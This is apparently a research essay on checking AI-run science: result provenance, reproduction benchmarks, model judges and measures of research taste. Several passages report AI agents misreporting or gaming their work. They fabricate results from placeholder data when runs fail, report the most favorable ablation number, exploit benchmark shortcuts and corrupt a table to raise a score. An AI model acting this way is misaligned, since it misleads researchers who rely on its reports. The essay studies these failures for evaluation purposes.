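| Importance | Other researchers should care | No |

### Did the code produce the number?

Early research agents often reported results that didn't come from real data. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from machine learning workshops and had a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The agent tended to make up results when its experiment failed to run, even when explicitly told not to. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the model is nearly two years old.

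*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found subtler problems in papers written with a newer model. The audit covered 75 papers on computer-systems problems, written by five automated research systems that all used Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reran the submitted code, looked up every reference and had a model compare each paper's method section with its code.

| System | Scores that matched on rerun | Invented references | Method section matched the code |
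|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The ranking is somewhat suspect because Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne and had to adapt the other four systems to these tasks. They acknowledge that AI Scientist-v2, which was designed for training models, suited the tasks poorly, and this lowered its score in the last column. The kinds of failure are more informative than the ranking.

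Many of the mismatched scores were real numbers from the wrong experiment. In one AI Scientist-v2 paper, the final program scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39, the score of another version tested in an ablation. The model writing the paper had summaries of all the experiments and picked the most favorable number. A check that only searches the logs for 25.39 would accept it.

Some newer systems therefore tie each number to a particular run. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a registry of every value the experiments produce, which the writing model can read but not change. A program then extracts each number from the draft and looks for it in the registry under the same experimental condition. The program rejects the draft if a number in the abstract or results has no match, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

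ScientistOne tags each sentence that contains a number with a pointer to a line in the experiment log. A program then compares the number with the log, allowing a difference of 5%. It matched 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%), and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the 80 in "80GB GPU". But a 5% allowance is too loose for many research results. In the memory example, it would accept 61.0% where the log has 64.0%, an error as large as the entire gain.

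*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes recording which earlier files led to each result, what evidence supports each claim, which check accepted or rejected it, and where a person intervened. Such records would make an audit easier, but a correctly copied number can still mislead. One DeepScientist paper treated a cost as a score where higher is better, so the worst result, 1035.1, looked like the best.

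### Can someone else get the same result?

A number can come from a real run and still be hard to reproduce. Although AutoResearchClaw has its registry, only 5 of its 12 scores matched when rerun. Meng and colleagues traced the failures to helper files missing from the submitted code, a different version of the scoring program, and random variation between runs.

Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 20 of them (83%) release their code, but only 9 (38%) release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. They did not test whether the released code works.

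AI agents have become very good at rerunning working code. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests this with 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In each task, an agent has to run a paper's code and answer questions about the output. At the hardest level, it gets the code, the data and a short description, but no instructions for running them. The benchmark's own agent solved 60% of tasks at the easiest level. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a score of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the hardest level.

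By June 2026 the hardest level was essentially solved. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several other agents missed only one. Of the original tasks, 15 contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that was already there. Nadgir and colleagues found these problems by reading the logs of strong agents, since weaker ones had rarely got far enough to run into them. The agents were also bad at judging their own work. In repeated trials, five agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence predicted which attempts had succeeded no better than chance.

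*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) objects that CORE-Bench draws on a website for packaged, runnable code, which favors projects that are already reproducible. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoided this by sorting 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference according to what their authors had released. For each paper they fixed one number to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and a trained model. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model and to 15% when it also had to write the code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so stronger agents would probably do better.

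A failed reproduction is harder to interpret than a successful one. In 76 of 400 runs by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Without a human reproduction for comparison, they could not tell whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the original paper was the cause. Separate attempts at the same paper can also produce different results. In summer 2026, Hugging Face invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from the ICML conference, claim by claim. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automatic judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of 2,226 papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

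### Grading a reproduction with a rubric

When an agent has to rebuild an entire paper, a single number says little about how far it got. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, had agents replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch, without access to the original code. They wrote a rubric for each paper together with one of its authors, for a total of 8,316 items of three types:

- **Code development:** the code appears to implement something correctly.
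- **Execution:** a particular step ran.
- **Result match:** the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

The items form a tree, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the branches below it. A branch for the memory module might give a weight of 1 to writing the module, 1 to training a model with it and 2 to finding a gain of about 3 points. An agent that did everything except find the gain would score 50% on that branch. Before grading, the submitted code runs on a fresh machine, which helps separate results the code can produce from results the agent only saved in a file.

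A model judge then grades each item, because an expert would need tens of hours per submission. Starace and colleagues compared several judges with human grading on replications of five papers. They chose OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost $66 per submission and reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of items deserving a pass that the judge passes, and a perfect score is 1. The judge disagreed with the experts on about one item in six. Such errors partly cancel when hundreds of items are averaged, unless the judge is consistently too lenient or too strict.

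Reading the code can't replace running it. On a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, OpenAI o1's scores had a correlation of just 0.48 with its scores on the full version.

The best model in the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for o1. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a system called AiScientist averaged 33.7% on all 20 papers, with the newer GPT-5.4 as the judge. Models have improved considerably since then.

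*PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) is a more recent benchmark, but it covers other sciences, with 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. Despite its name, it has no connection to OpenAI's benchmark. Programs check units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and a model judge handles items that need knowledge of the field. GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 59.1% of the available points but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. Agents did worst on validation, the stage where they have to show that their output supports the paper's claim.

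All these benchmarks have the advantage that somebody already knows which result the agent should find, which isn't true of new research. They also don't test whether the original paper was right about the cause. A perfect replication of the memory paper would produce the same 3-point gain with the same 20% increase in parameters.

### Do the statistics support the comparison?

If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.63 points. The 3-point gain is 4.7 times the standard error, far more than variation between random seeds would usually produce. A program can do this calculation instantly if it has the results of every run.

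If the agent had tried 20 useless modules and reported only the best one, there would be about a 40% chance that its gain looked significant at the usual 5% level. A program can correct for the other 19 if it finds them in the logs. Ding and colleagues found that 16 of their 24 systems disclose how they selected their results, so readers can't tell how results were selected for the other eight.

### Is the explanation right?

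Switching off the memory module to test it also removes the module's extra parameters. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a research system, XCIENTIST, that may not credit a component with a gain just because the component can be switched off. The system must either run a matched comparison or limit its conclusion to the complete model. Under this rule, the agent could write that the model with the module scores higher, but not that the module's memory is the reason.

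For a matched comparison, the agent could replace the module with ordinary layers that have the same number of parameters. If five such models average 63.6%, the module's advantage is 0.4 points, less than one standard error, so size probably explains most of the gain. If they average 61.2% instead, size doesn't explain the gain, but the module might still help by making training more stable. The agent could also test whether the gain is largest on questions about facts far back in the text, as the memory explanation predicts.

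A program can run these tests, but as with the design of an experiment, it can't tell whether a rival explanation is missing. Language models can help find more of these explanations. AutoResearchClaw, for example, has one agent propose hypotheses, another look for confounds in them, and a third question the results. But several copies of one model may all miss the same explanation.

A paper can have reproducible scores and still do poorly in review. All 12 of ScientistOne's tested scores matched on rerun, but an automatic reviewer accepted only 6 of its 15 papers and gave them an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness. Across all five systems, the most common complaints were missing comparisons with published methods and reliance on proxy measurements, which checking more numbers would not have fixed.

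Mistaken explanations do more damage when a system uses them to plan its next experiment. Ding and colleagues therefore looked for systems in which an outside check, such as a physical measurement, decides whether to revise a hypothesis. Nine of the 24 systems feed results back into the next step. Seven of them respond only to a score or an automatic review, and there is no evidence of how the eighth one's feedback works. The ninth, a materials-science platform from 2020 called CAMEO, uses physical measurements to select its next experiment but doesn't use a language model. None of the systems built on language models has an externally validated check inside its loop. One of these, ChatBattery, used laboratory synthesis only to confirm its final candidate.

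Ding and colleagues warn that this finding depends on judgment calls. One person classified all the systems, and a second independently classified ten of them using only the abstracts. The two agreed 90% of the time on what a system had released, but only 50% of the time on its level of autonomy and 60% on how it selected results. The figures for code and seeds are therefore more reliable than the count of validated loops.

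### What model judges get wrong

Model judges are least reliable when they have to give an overall verdict on a finished paper. In *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), six automated research systems wrote papers based on summaries of eight award-winning ones. Three automatic reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 papers that were long enough to review. Human experts then reviewed those ten, mostly recommended rejection, and flagged invented or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The experts knew AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious. The systems also used older models such as GPT-4o.

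The choice of judge can greatly change the outcome. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to human ones ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on the judging model. In another, model reviewers gave papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth about two independent votes. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula puts their worth at

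$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Nine judges worth two votes implies a $\rho$ of about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth only 2.3. Majority votes can also miss a problem that some judges see. One program in Meng and colleagues' audit raised its score by moving values between the columns of a table, which ruined the data. Two of five judges objected, so the program passed.

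Human reviewers are a weak standard too. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts, and reviewers of the same manuscript agreed only weakly. In *MLR-Bench*, a model judge's scores differed from an expert's by about as much as two experts' scores differed, so the model was a reasonable substitute for one more reviewer, though that is a fairly low standard.

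The case for model judges is much stronger at the lower layers, where they can inspect evidence that reviewers rarely have time to read. In *MLR-Bench*, the experts mostly read the papers and flagged implausible numbers, while the model judge also read the code and logs and caught more of the invented results. Salunkhe and colleagues instructed their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to treat an agent's report as unverified. It traced each number to the run that produced it, recalculated scores from saved output when in doubt, and gave zero to numbers copied from the original paper. The agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, and the judge confirmed 73. Its verdicts agreed with human graders' at an F1 of 0.82.

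That is good enough to sort through hundreds of runs, though a person should still check any verdict that matters. The judge works because it answers a narrow question, such as whether a log supports a number, and the answer is in the files. If nobody ran the comparison, the files may not show whether extra parameters explain a gain.

Importance is even harder to check, because the evidence may not exist for years. In Gaddipati and colleagues' study, human and automatic ratings of a paper's significance had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.29 for the overall ratings, though both figures are rough because they come from at most ten papers. Even perfect agreement would show only that people and models rate the same papers highly, and no one yet knows which papers will prove useful. Salunkhe and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let agents run experiments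 but still decide for themselves which results to trust.

### Rating on the six criteria

| Criterion | Number | Reproduction | Statistics | Explanation | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard of success | Strong | Strong once someone sets a tolerance | Fairly strong | Weak until someone names the rivals | Weak |
| Verification latency | Seconds | As long as the run | Seconds once the runs are done | One or more new experiments | Months to years |
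| Cost per check | Low | Another run | Low, unless it needs more runs | A matched experiment for each rival | Expert time |
| Noise | Very low | Moderate, from seeds and hardware | Known, if all attempts count | Moderate for experiments, high for opinions | High |
| Fidelity | Good for copying errors only | Good for repeatability, poor for causes | Good for ruling out chance | Fair against named rivals | Poor |
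| Resistance to gaming | Good if the writer can't edit the logs | Fairly good on a fresh machine | Poor if failed attempts can disappear | Weak: an agent can test only easy rivals | Weak: persuasive writing helps |

Checks that take little effort can come first, so that experts read only the papers that pass them. Meng and colleagues tested the scores of 60 papers, and 18 would have failed at the rerun, before anyone read them. Some of those 18 failed because of a missing file or random variation, so a laboratory should let an automated research system repair its submission before discarding the result.

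## What could count as a check on the choice of research direction?

A laboratory deciding what to study for the next few years has to judge a problem's importance without the results that a finished paper provides. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, separates strategic taste, which is skill at choosing problems, from tactical taste, which is skill at designing experiments and reading their results. Pilot runs and predictions help with tactical choices, such as which of two methods will score higher, but strategic choices are much harder to check.

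### A bet that looked wrong for two decades

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten zip codes. Neural networks later fell out of favor. In 1995, Vladimir Vapnik, who helped develop a rival method called the support vector machine, bet a colleague a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of the day. In 2012, a larger network of the same basic type, trained on 1.2 million photographs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

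For much of the time in between, researchers who judged methods by their results would have had good reason to drop neural networks, because other methods did as well or better on most tasks with the data and chips available.

The outcome also depends on who carries out the work. Suppose a laboratory gives a direction an even chance of being good. A team working on a good direction succeeds 30% of the time, and a team working on a bad one always fails. If the team fails, the chance that the direction was good is still

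$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.41$$

Three years of work may therefore move the estimate by only nine percentage points.

A success is hard to interpret too, because a laboratory doesn't learn what its other options would have achieved. Spending a year on optimizers and cutting training costs by 10% was a good choice if the next-best project would have saved 5%, but a bad one if it would have saved 30%.

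### Predicting citations

Citations are a convenient proxy because databases already count them. They influence hiring and funding. *A Measure of Research Taste* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) uses them to measure the taste of individual researchers.

*TastyBench* asks whether language models can predict how fast papers gain citations. The test has five steps:

1. Its authors collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for math, coding or reasoning.
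2. They ranked these papers by citations per month over the first 15 months.
3. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results.
4. The model under test compared the ideas in pairs and recommended which project to pursue. Its choices produced a second ranking, using the Elo rating system from chess.
5. The correlation between the two rankings is the model's score.

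Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally poorly, even when told that fast citations were the only goal. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 papers, didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a score of 0.525 when given full introductions and methods sections, but those often discuss the results.

The paper concludes that these models don't have superhuman taste. It also describes citation speed as a doubtful proxy, because it may reflect a famous author or a large computing budget. All 38 papers were published successes, so the test can't show whether a model recognizes ideas that will fail. There is also no human score for comparison.

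The sample is also small. With 38 papers, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.32 about one time in 20, so the test could easily miss a modest skill. The papers were similar in topic and all fairly successful, which makes them harder to rank than the options a laboratory usually has.

### How far experts agree

Experts can rank directions before any work begins. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

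| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. After discussion, only the strongly confident judgments did better than that, and they made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept strongly confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate experts agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, give or take about 10 points, and nearly all the other models scored within the range of chance. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, objected that about ten minutes per proposal is too little time to form a considered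 opinion.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that experts prefer the better research. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas that experts had already rated, the scores from before and after the work was done were only weakly related.

### Forecasts, adoption and benchmark gains

A forecast is easier to score than an opinion because it eventually turns out right or wrong. Suppose a model gives a direction the probability $p$ of reaching a stated goal within five years, and $o$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, measures the error. But this works only if somebody pursues the direction and the goal is stated in advance, and the main benefit of a new direction may be one that nobody thought to list.

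Adoption of a new method is better evidence than citations that the research direction was a good choice, because switching methods takes time and carries risk for the adopter. But adoption comes late, and it depends on the available software and chips as well as on the method's merit.

Benchmark gains can appear within days, but they favor directions that immediately improve scores on existing tests. A small benchmark, for example, would have understated the Transformer's value. Sometimes the right benchmark doesn't exist yet, as with ImageNet in 1995.

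### Choosing which questions deserve a check

All these proxies judge a direction that somebody has already proposed. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed direction from deciding which questions to consider. Judging a proposal resembles checking an answer, and researchers can at least build tests for it. One such test, SoundnessBench, uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals.

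A better check doesn't help with choosing the question, because every check takes the question as given. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks improving the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. At one point its internal score kept rising while its results on an outside target didn't improve. The system detected this and stopped relying on the internal score. But people had chosen the outside target, and nothing in the system could have shown whether it was the right one.

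Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure frame lock-in. They suggest measuring how much evidence a system needs before it abandons an outdated goal, or whether it drops a line of work that later proves to be a dead end while that work's own metric is still improving. According to the survey, no benchmark measures this yet.

The survey's warning that measurable problems may displace important ones comes from *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). They call it the McNamara fallacy, after the US defense secretary known for managing the Vietnam War by numbers. People measure what is easy to measure, then treat everything else as if it didn't exist. In battery research, for example, a system can search for materials with high predicted conductivity, but somebody has to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease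 of manufacture.

Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million scientific papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics shrank by 4.63% as AI use spread. This is a correlation, and fields with plentiful data may attract both AI tools and many researchers. If AI did cause the narrowing, the scientists who contributed to it tended to receive more citations.

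Models may also suggest a narrower range of questions than people do. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), models' ideas cluster around particular patterns, while human papers are more varied. If most laboratories used similar models to help choose directions, they would tend to choose the same ones. An unpopular direction, such as neural networks in the 1990s, might then have nobody working on it.

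### Research as fuzz testing

Laboratories could rely less on taste by trying many ideas. In fuzz testing, a tool runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs, and an automatic detector reports any crash. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research has the same structure, with many attempts, few successes and a need to decide what to try next.

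Most runs of a fuzzer, which tests a program on many generated inputs, find no bug. Good fuzzers therefore also record coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input reached, and concentrate on inputs that reach new parts. An agent choosing research directions would need a sign of progress that is similarly easy to measure, such as whether an experiment ruled out an explanation. It would also need a separate final test that it can't use to guide its search, because an agent can learn to raise any score it sees repeatedly. Even coverage is an imperfect guide, since the fuzzer with the most coverage doesn't always find the most bugs.

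He and colleagues tried this with an agent that had to discover the law governing a simulated physical world. After each experiment, they showed it how badly its current law fitted the data and what range of conditions it had explored. With this information, the agent identified three hidden kinds of particle and its explanation scored 1.0, compared with 0.4 without it. The pass mark was 0.75. They ran the agent once each way and present the comparison as an existence proof, not an evaluation.

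Their analogy covers the search for answers to a stated problem, and they explicitly exclude choosing the problem. A fuzzer starts with a program to test and a definition of a crash, but a laboratory choosing a research direction may have no equally clear sign of success. For example, a mass trial of directions in 1995 might well have recorded neural networks as a failure.

### Can a model learn taste from scored outcomes?

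Human researchers develop taste by trying ideas and seeing what happens. A person can follow only a limited number of projects in a career, but a model could learn from the outcomes of hundreds of thousands.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They assembled about 700,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and rewarded models for using the titles and abstracts to pick the more cited paper in each pair. One model, Qwen3-30B, improved on every test below.

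| Test | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 66.3% | 80.6% |
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.6% | 78.2% |
| Peer-review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 87.7% |
| Citations of biology papers | 45.0% | 71.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best model without this training, scored 75.7% on the main test. Answers counted only if the model chose the same paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The gains on later papers, on another measure and in another field make memorization an unlikely explanation.

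It is less clear that the model learned to choose directions. Abstracts usually report results, so the model was often judging a finished success. *TastyBench* removed the results and found little skill, though its papers were also more alike. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can expect to receive:

$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

Here $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations to paper $p$ in year $t$. In practice the count could include only citations so far, little more than a year's worth for a paper from 2025. Training on such counts would teach a model to undervalue work that takes two decades to prove useful.

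Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas that their citation-trained judge would choose. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, but a panel of three other models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When an ordinary model without citation training replaced the citation-trained judge in training, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the gain didn't come from learning what gets cited.

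*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) predicts that laboratories will apply reinforcement learning to the whole path from idea to code, experiment and result. Measured results would be a better reward than citations, and a laboratory can collect thousands of them if each experiment takes minutes. But a laboratory with 20 teams, each spending three years on a research direction, would know the outcomes of fewer than 70 directions after a decade.

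### If most progress is incremental

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that AI could greatly speed up research without ever acquiring good taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude does well. People could keep choosing the directions, which Anthropic describes as a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person would steer far more research than before. If that share were 5% and the rest took no time, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold speedup.

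Anthropic's best example is a safety project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

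Anthropic also suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability", which models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. It cites its next-step test as an early sign of this. But it acknowledges that great judgment might not come from more computing and data, in which case progress could stall until someone has a new idea. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company deeplearning.ai, is more skeptical and says that AI able to keep improving itself will probably require several breakthroughs.

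The history of language models is mixed evidence for Anthropic's argument. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency up to 2023. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another 3.7. Because such gains multiply, their share of the total is best measured in logarithms:

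$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88$$

The other changes in the reconstruction together contributed a factor of only about 2.6. These numbers rely on extrapolation from small models and leave out better training data. An earlier estimate put the total gain at a factor of 22,000. If small improvements explain the entire difference between that estimate and the reconstruction, the two large improvements still account for 72% of the gain on the same scale.

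This is a serious problem for the claim that rare ideas matter less. But the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power, so years of scaling up produced much of its value. Scaling up is the incremental work Anthropic has in mind.

Taste also matters because better choices yield more insight from the same computing, according to *TastyBench*. Suppose one researcher's ideas work one time in three and another's one time in ten. The second needs 3.3 times as many experiments for the same number of successes. Running the extra experiments is practical when each is a five-minute training run, but not when a direction occupies a large share of a laboratory's chips for a year. As AI makes experiments quicker to write, computing becomes the scarcer resource and the choice of direction matters more. Anthropic reports that its employees already have far more ideas than they can pursue.

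### Rating on the six criteria

| Criterion | Judging a proposed direction | Choosing which questions to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard of success | Weak: experts agree mainly when they are very confident | Very weak |
| Verification latency | Minutes for a model's opinion, months for citations, years for the outcome | Years, and a neglected question may never get an answer |
| Cost per check | Low for most proxies, years of a team's work for the outcome | Unknown, because nobody can list all the alternatives |
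| Noise | High: one outcome reflects both the idea and the team | High |
| Fidelity | Poor for citations and opinions, fair for later adoption | Unknown |
| Resistance to gaming | Poor: fashionable topics attract citations | Poor: a system can choose questions on which it will score well |

A direct check would be to assign each of two rival directions to several teams and compare the results. If results differ as much between teams on the same direction as between the two directions, the formula for comparing training recipes gives about 16 teams per direction. Few laboratories could spare 32 teams for three years to check one choice.

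## Do AI systems do better on work that can be checked?

If verifier's law is right, AI systems should do best on work that a program can score, such as writing kernels, fixing crashes and tuning training settings, and worst on explaining results and choosing research directions. An agent writing a kernel has usually been trained on similar checks and can run one as it works, neither of which is true of an agent choosing a research direction.

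This prediction is hard to test fairly, because a check that helps AI do the work also makes the work easier to measure. People score the hard-to-check work, and they are slow and often disagree, so fewer scores exist for it. Even so, METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI published relevant results in the fall of 2026.

### METR's tasks with and without clear answers

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the horizon starts at $H_0$, then after $t$ months it is

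$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/3.6}$$

so it grows about tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

*ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026) describes METR's tests of models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 222 older tasks and 36 harder new ones. Some of the new tasks require judgment, and the results depend heavily on the kind of work.

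| Task | What the result is compared with | How the best models did |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and optimization | Tests and measurements | METR often couldn't find experts who could beat them |
| Scoring critiques of philosophical arguments | Experts' scores | Better than the estimate for experts with 5 minutes, worse than for experts with 15 |
| Designing new AI evaluations | The standards of METR's researchers | No design was informative enough to include in METR's report |
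| Grading AI-designed evaluations | METR researchers' grades | Close for a weaker model's work, too generous for work by an equal or stronger model |

Verifier's law predicts this pattern. The philosophy task is especially informative because it is short. Models with a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour programming task still do worse than an expert who has thought about an argument for 15 minutes. These times differ by a factor of more than 100, but the ratio is only a rough indication of the gap because the 27 hours is based on a success rate, while the 15 minutes is just how long the experts had. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would close a hundredfold gap in about two years, though nobody has shown that their judgment of arguments improves at that rate.

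News accounts differ on how useful the evaluations designed by models were. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. According to Antipov, the staff found none informative enough to include in their report, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 came close to an acceptable standard. A year earlier, every model METR tested had been clearly unsatisfactory. Antipov's version supports a weaker conclusion, because a design can fall short of publication and still contain something useful. In both accounts, no model produced an evaluation that METR wanted to use unchanged.

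The models also tended to propose familiar tests with automatically checkable answers, even when METR asked for another kind. This tendency may come from training on such tasks, or from training on text about benchmarks, most of which have the same form. Either way, a laboratory that let these models design its evaluations would get more tests of abilities it can already measure.

Grading was a separate weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's designs an average of 0.2 higher than a human expert did. It was much better at grading designs from a weaker model, so testing a grader on weak work would overestimate how well it grades strong work.

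The time horizons are less certain than their doubling time. For 31 of the 36 new tasks, METR relied on specialists' estimates of how long a person would need, because some tasks would take hundreds of hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is 48 times as long as 15 minutes, so this kind of error can't explain the difference between programming and philosophy.

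### OpenAI's success rates

Unlike METR, which chooses its own tasks, OpenAI has data on tasks that its researchers gave to agents. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that agents succeeded without help on 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rates varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, at the extremes, agents succeeded at about 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs and failed at about 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a trained model to produce answers.

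If performance depended only on how easily work can be checked, the order would be reversed, with AI systems doing better on inference code than on monitoring. Engineers can test new inference code against a slower version, as they do with kernels. Monitoring is harder to check because people may never discover a slight instability that the agent misses.

The difference in how well people can check the two kinds of work may itself have distorted the rates. With $p$ for the share of tasks that agents really complete correctly, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ again for the shares of wrong work accepted and right work rejected, the measured success rate is

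$$m = p\,(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\,\rho^+$$

Suppose agents do half of their inference code tasks and half of their monitoring tasks correctly, and nobody mistakes a success for a failure. If tests catch every faulty piece of inference code, the measured success rate for inference code is 50%. If 60% of the failures on monitoring tasks go unnoticed, the measured success rate for monitoring is 80%. Agents would then appear to be better at monitoring, even though it is harder to check and they do both equally well.

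Uneventful runs also make monitoring look easy. If three in four runs have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 75% of the time. The 79% figure would be much more informative if OpenAI split it into runs that needed an intervention and runs that didn't.

Agents probably also find inference code harder. It has to produce the right output quickly while coordinating many chips, and one mistake can spoil the whole result. Good tests make it safer to let agents keep trying, but don't guarantee that the agents will succeed.

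According to OpenAI's September 2026 report, the company calculated its earlier success rates by having an AI classifier search records of the agents' work for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. The rates left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed more of the hard-to-check work than the easy-to-check work.

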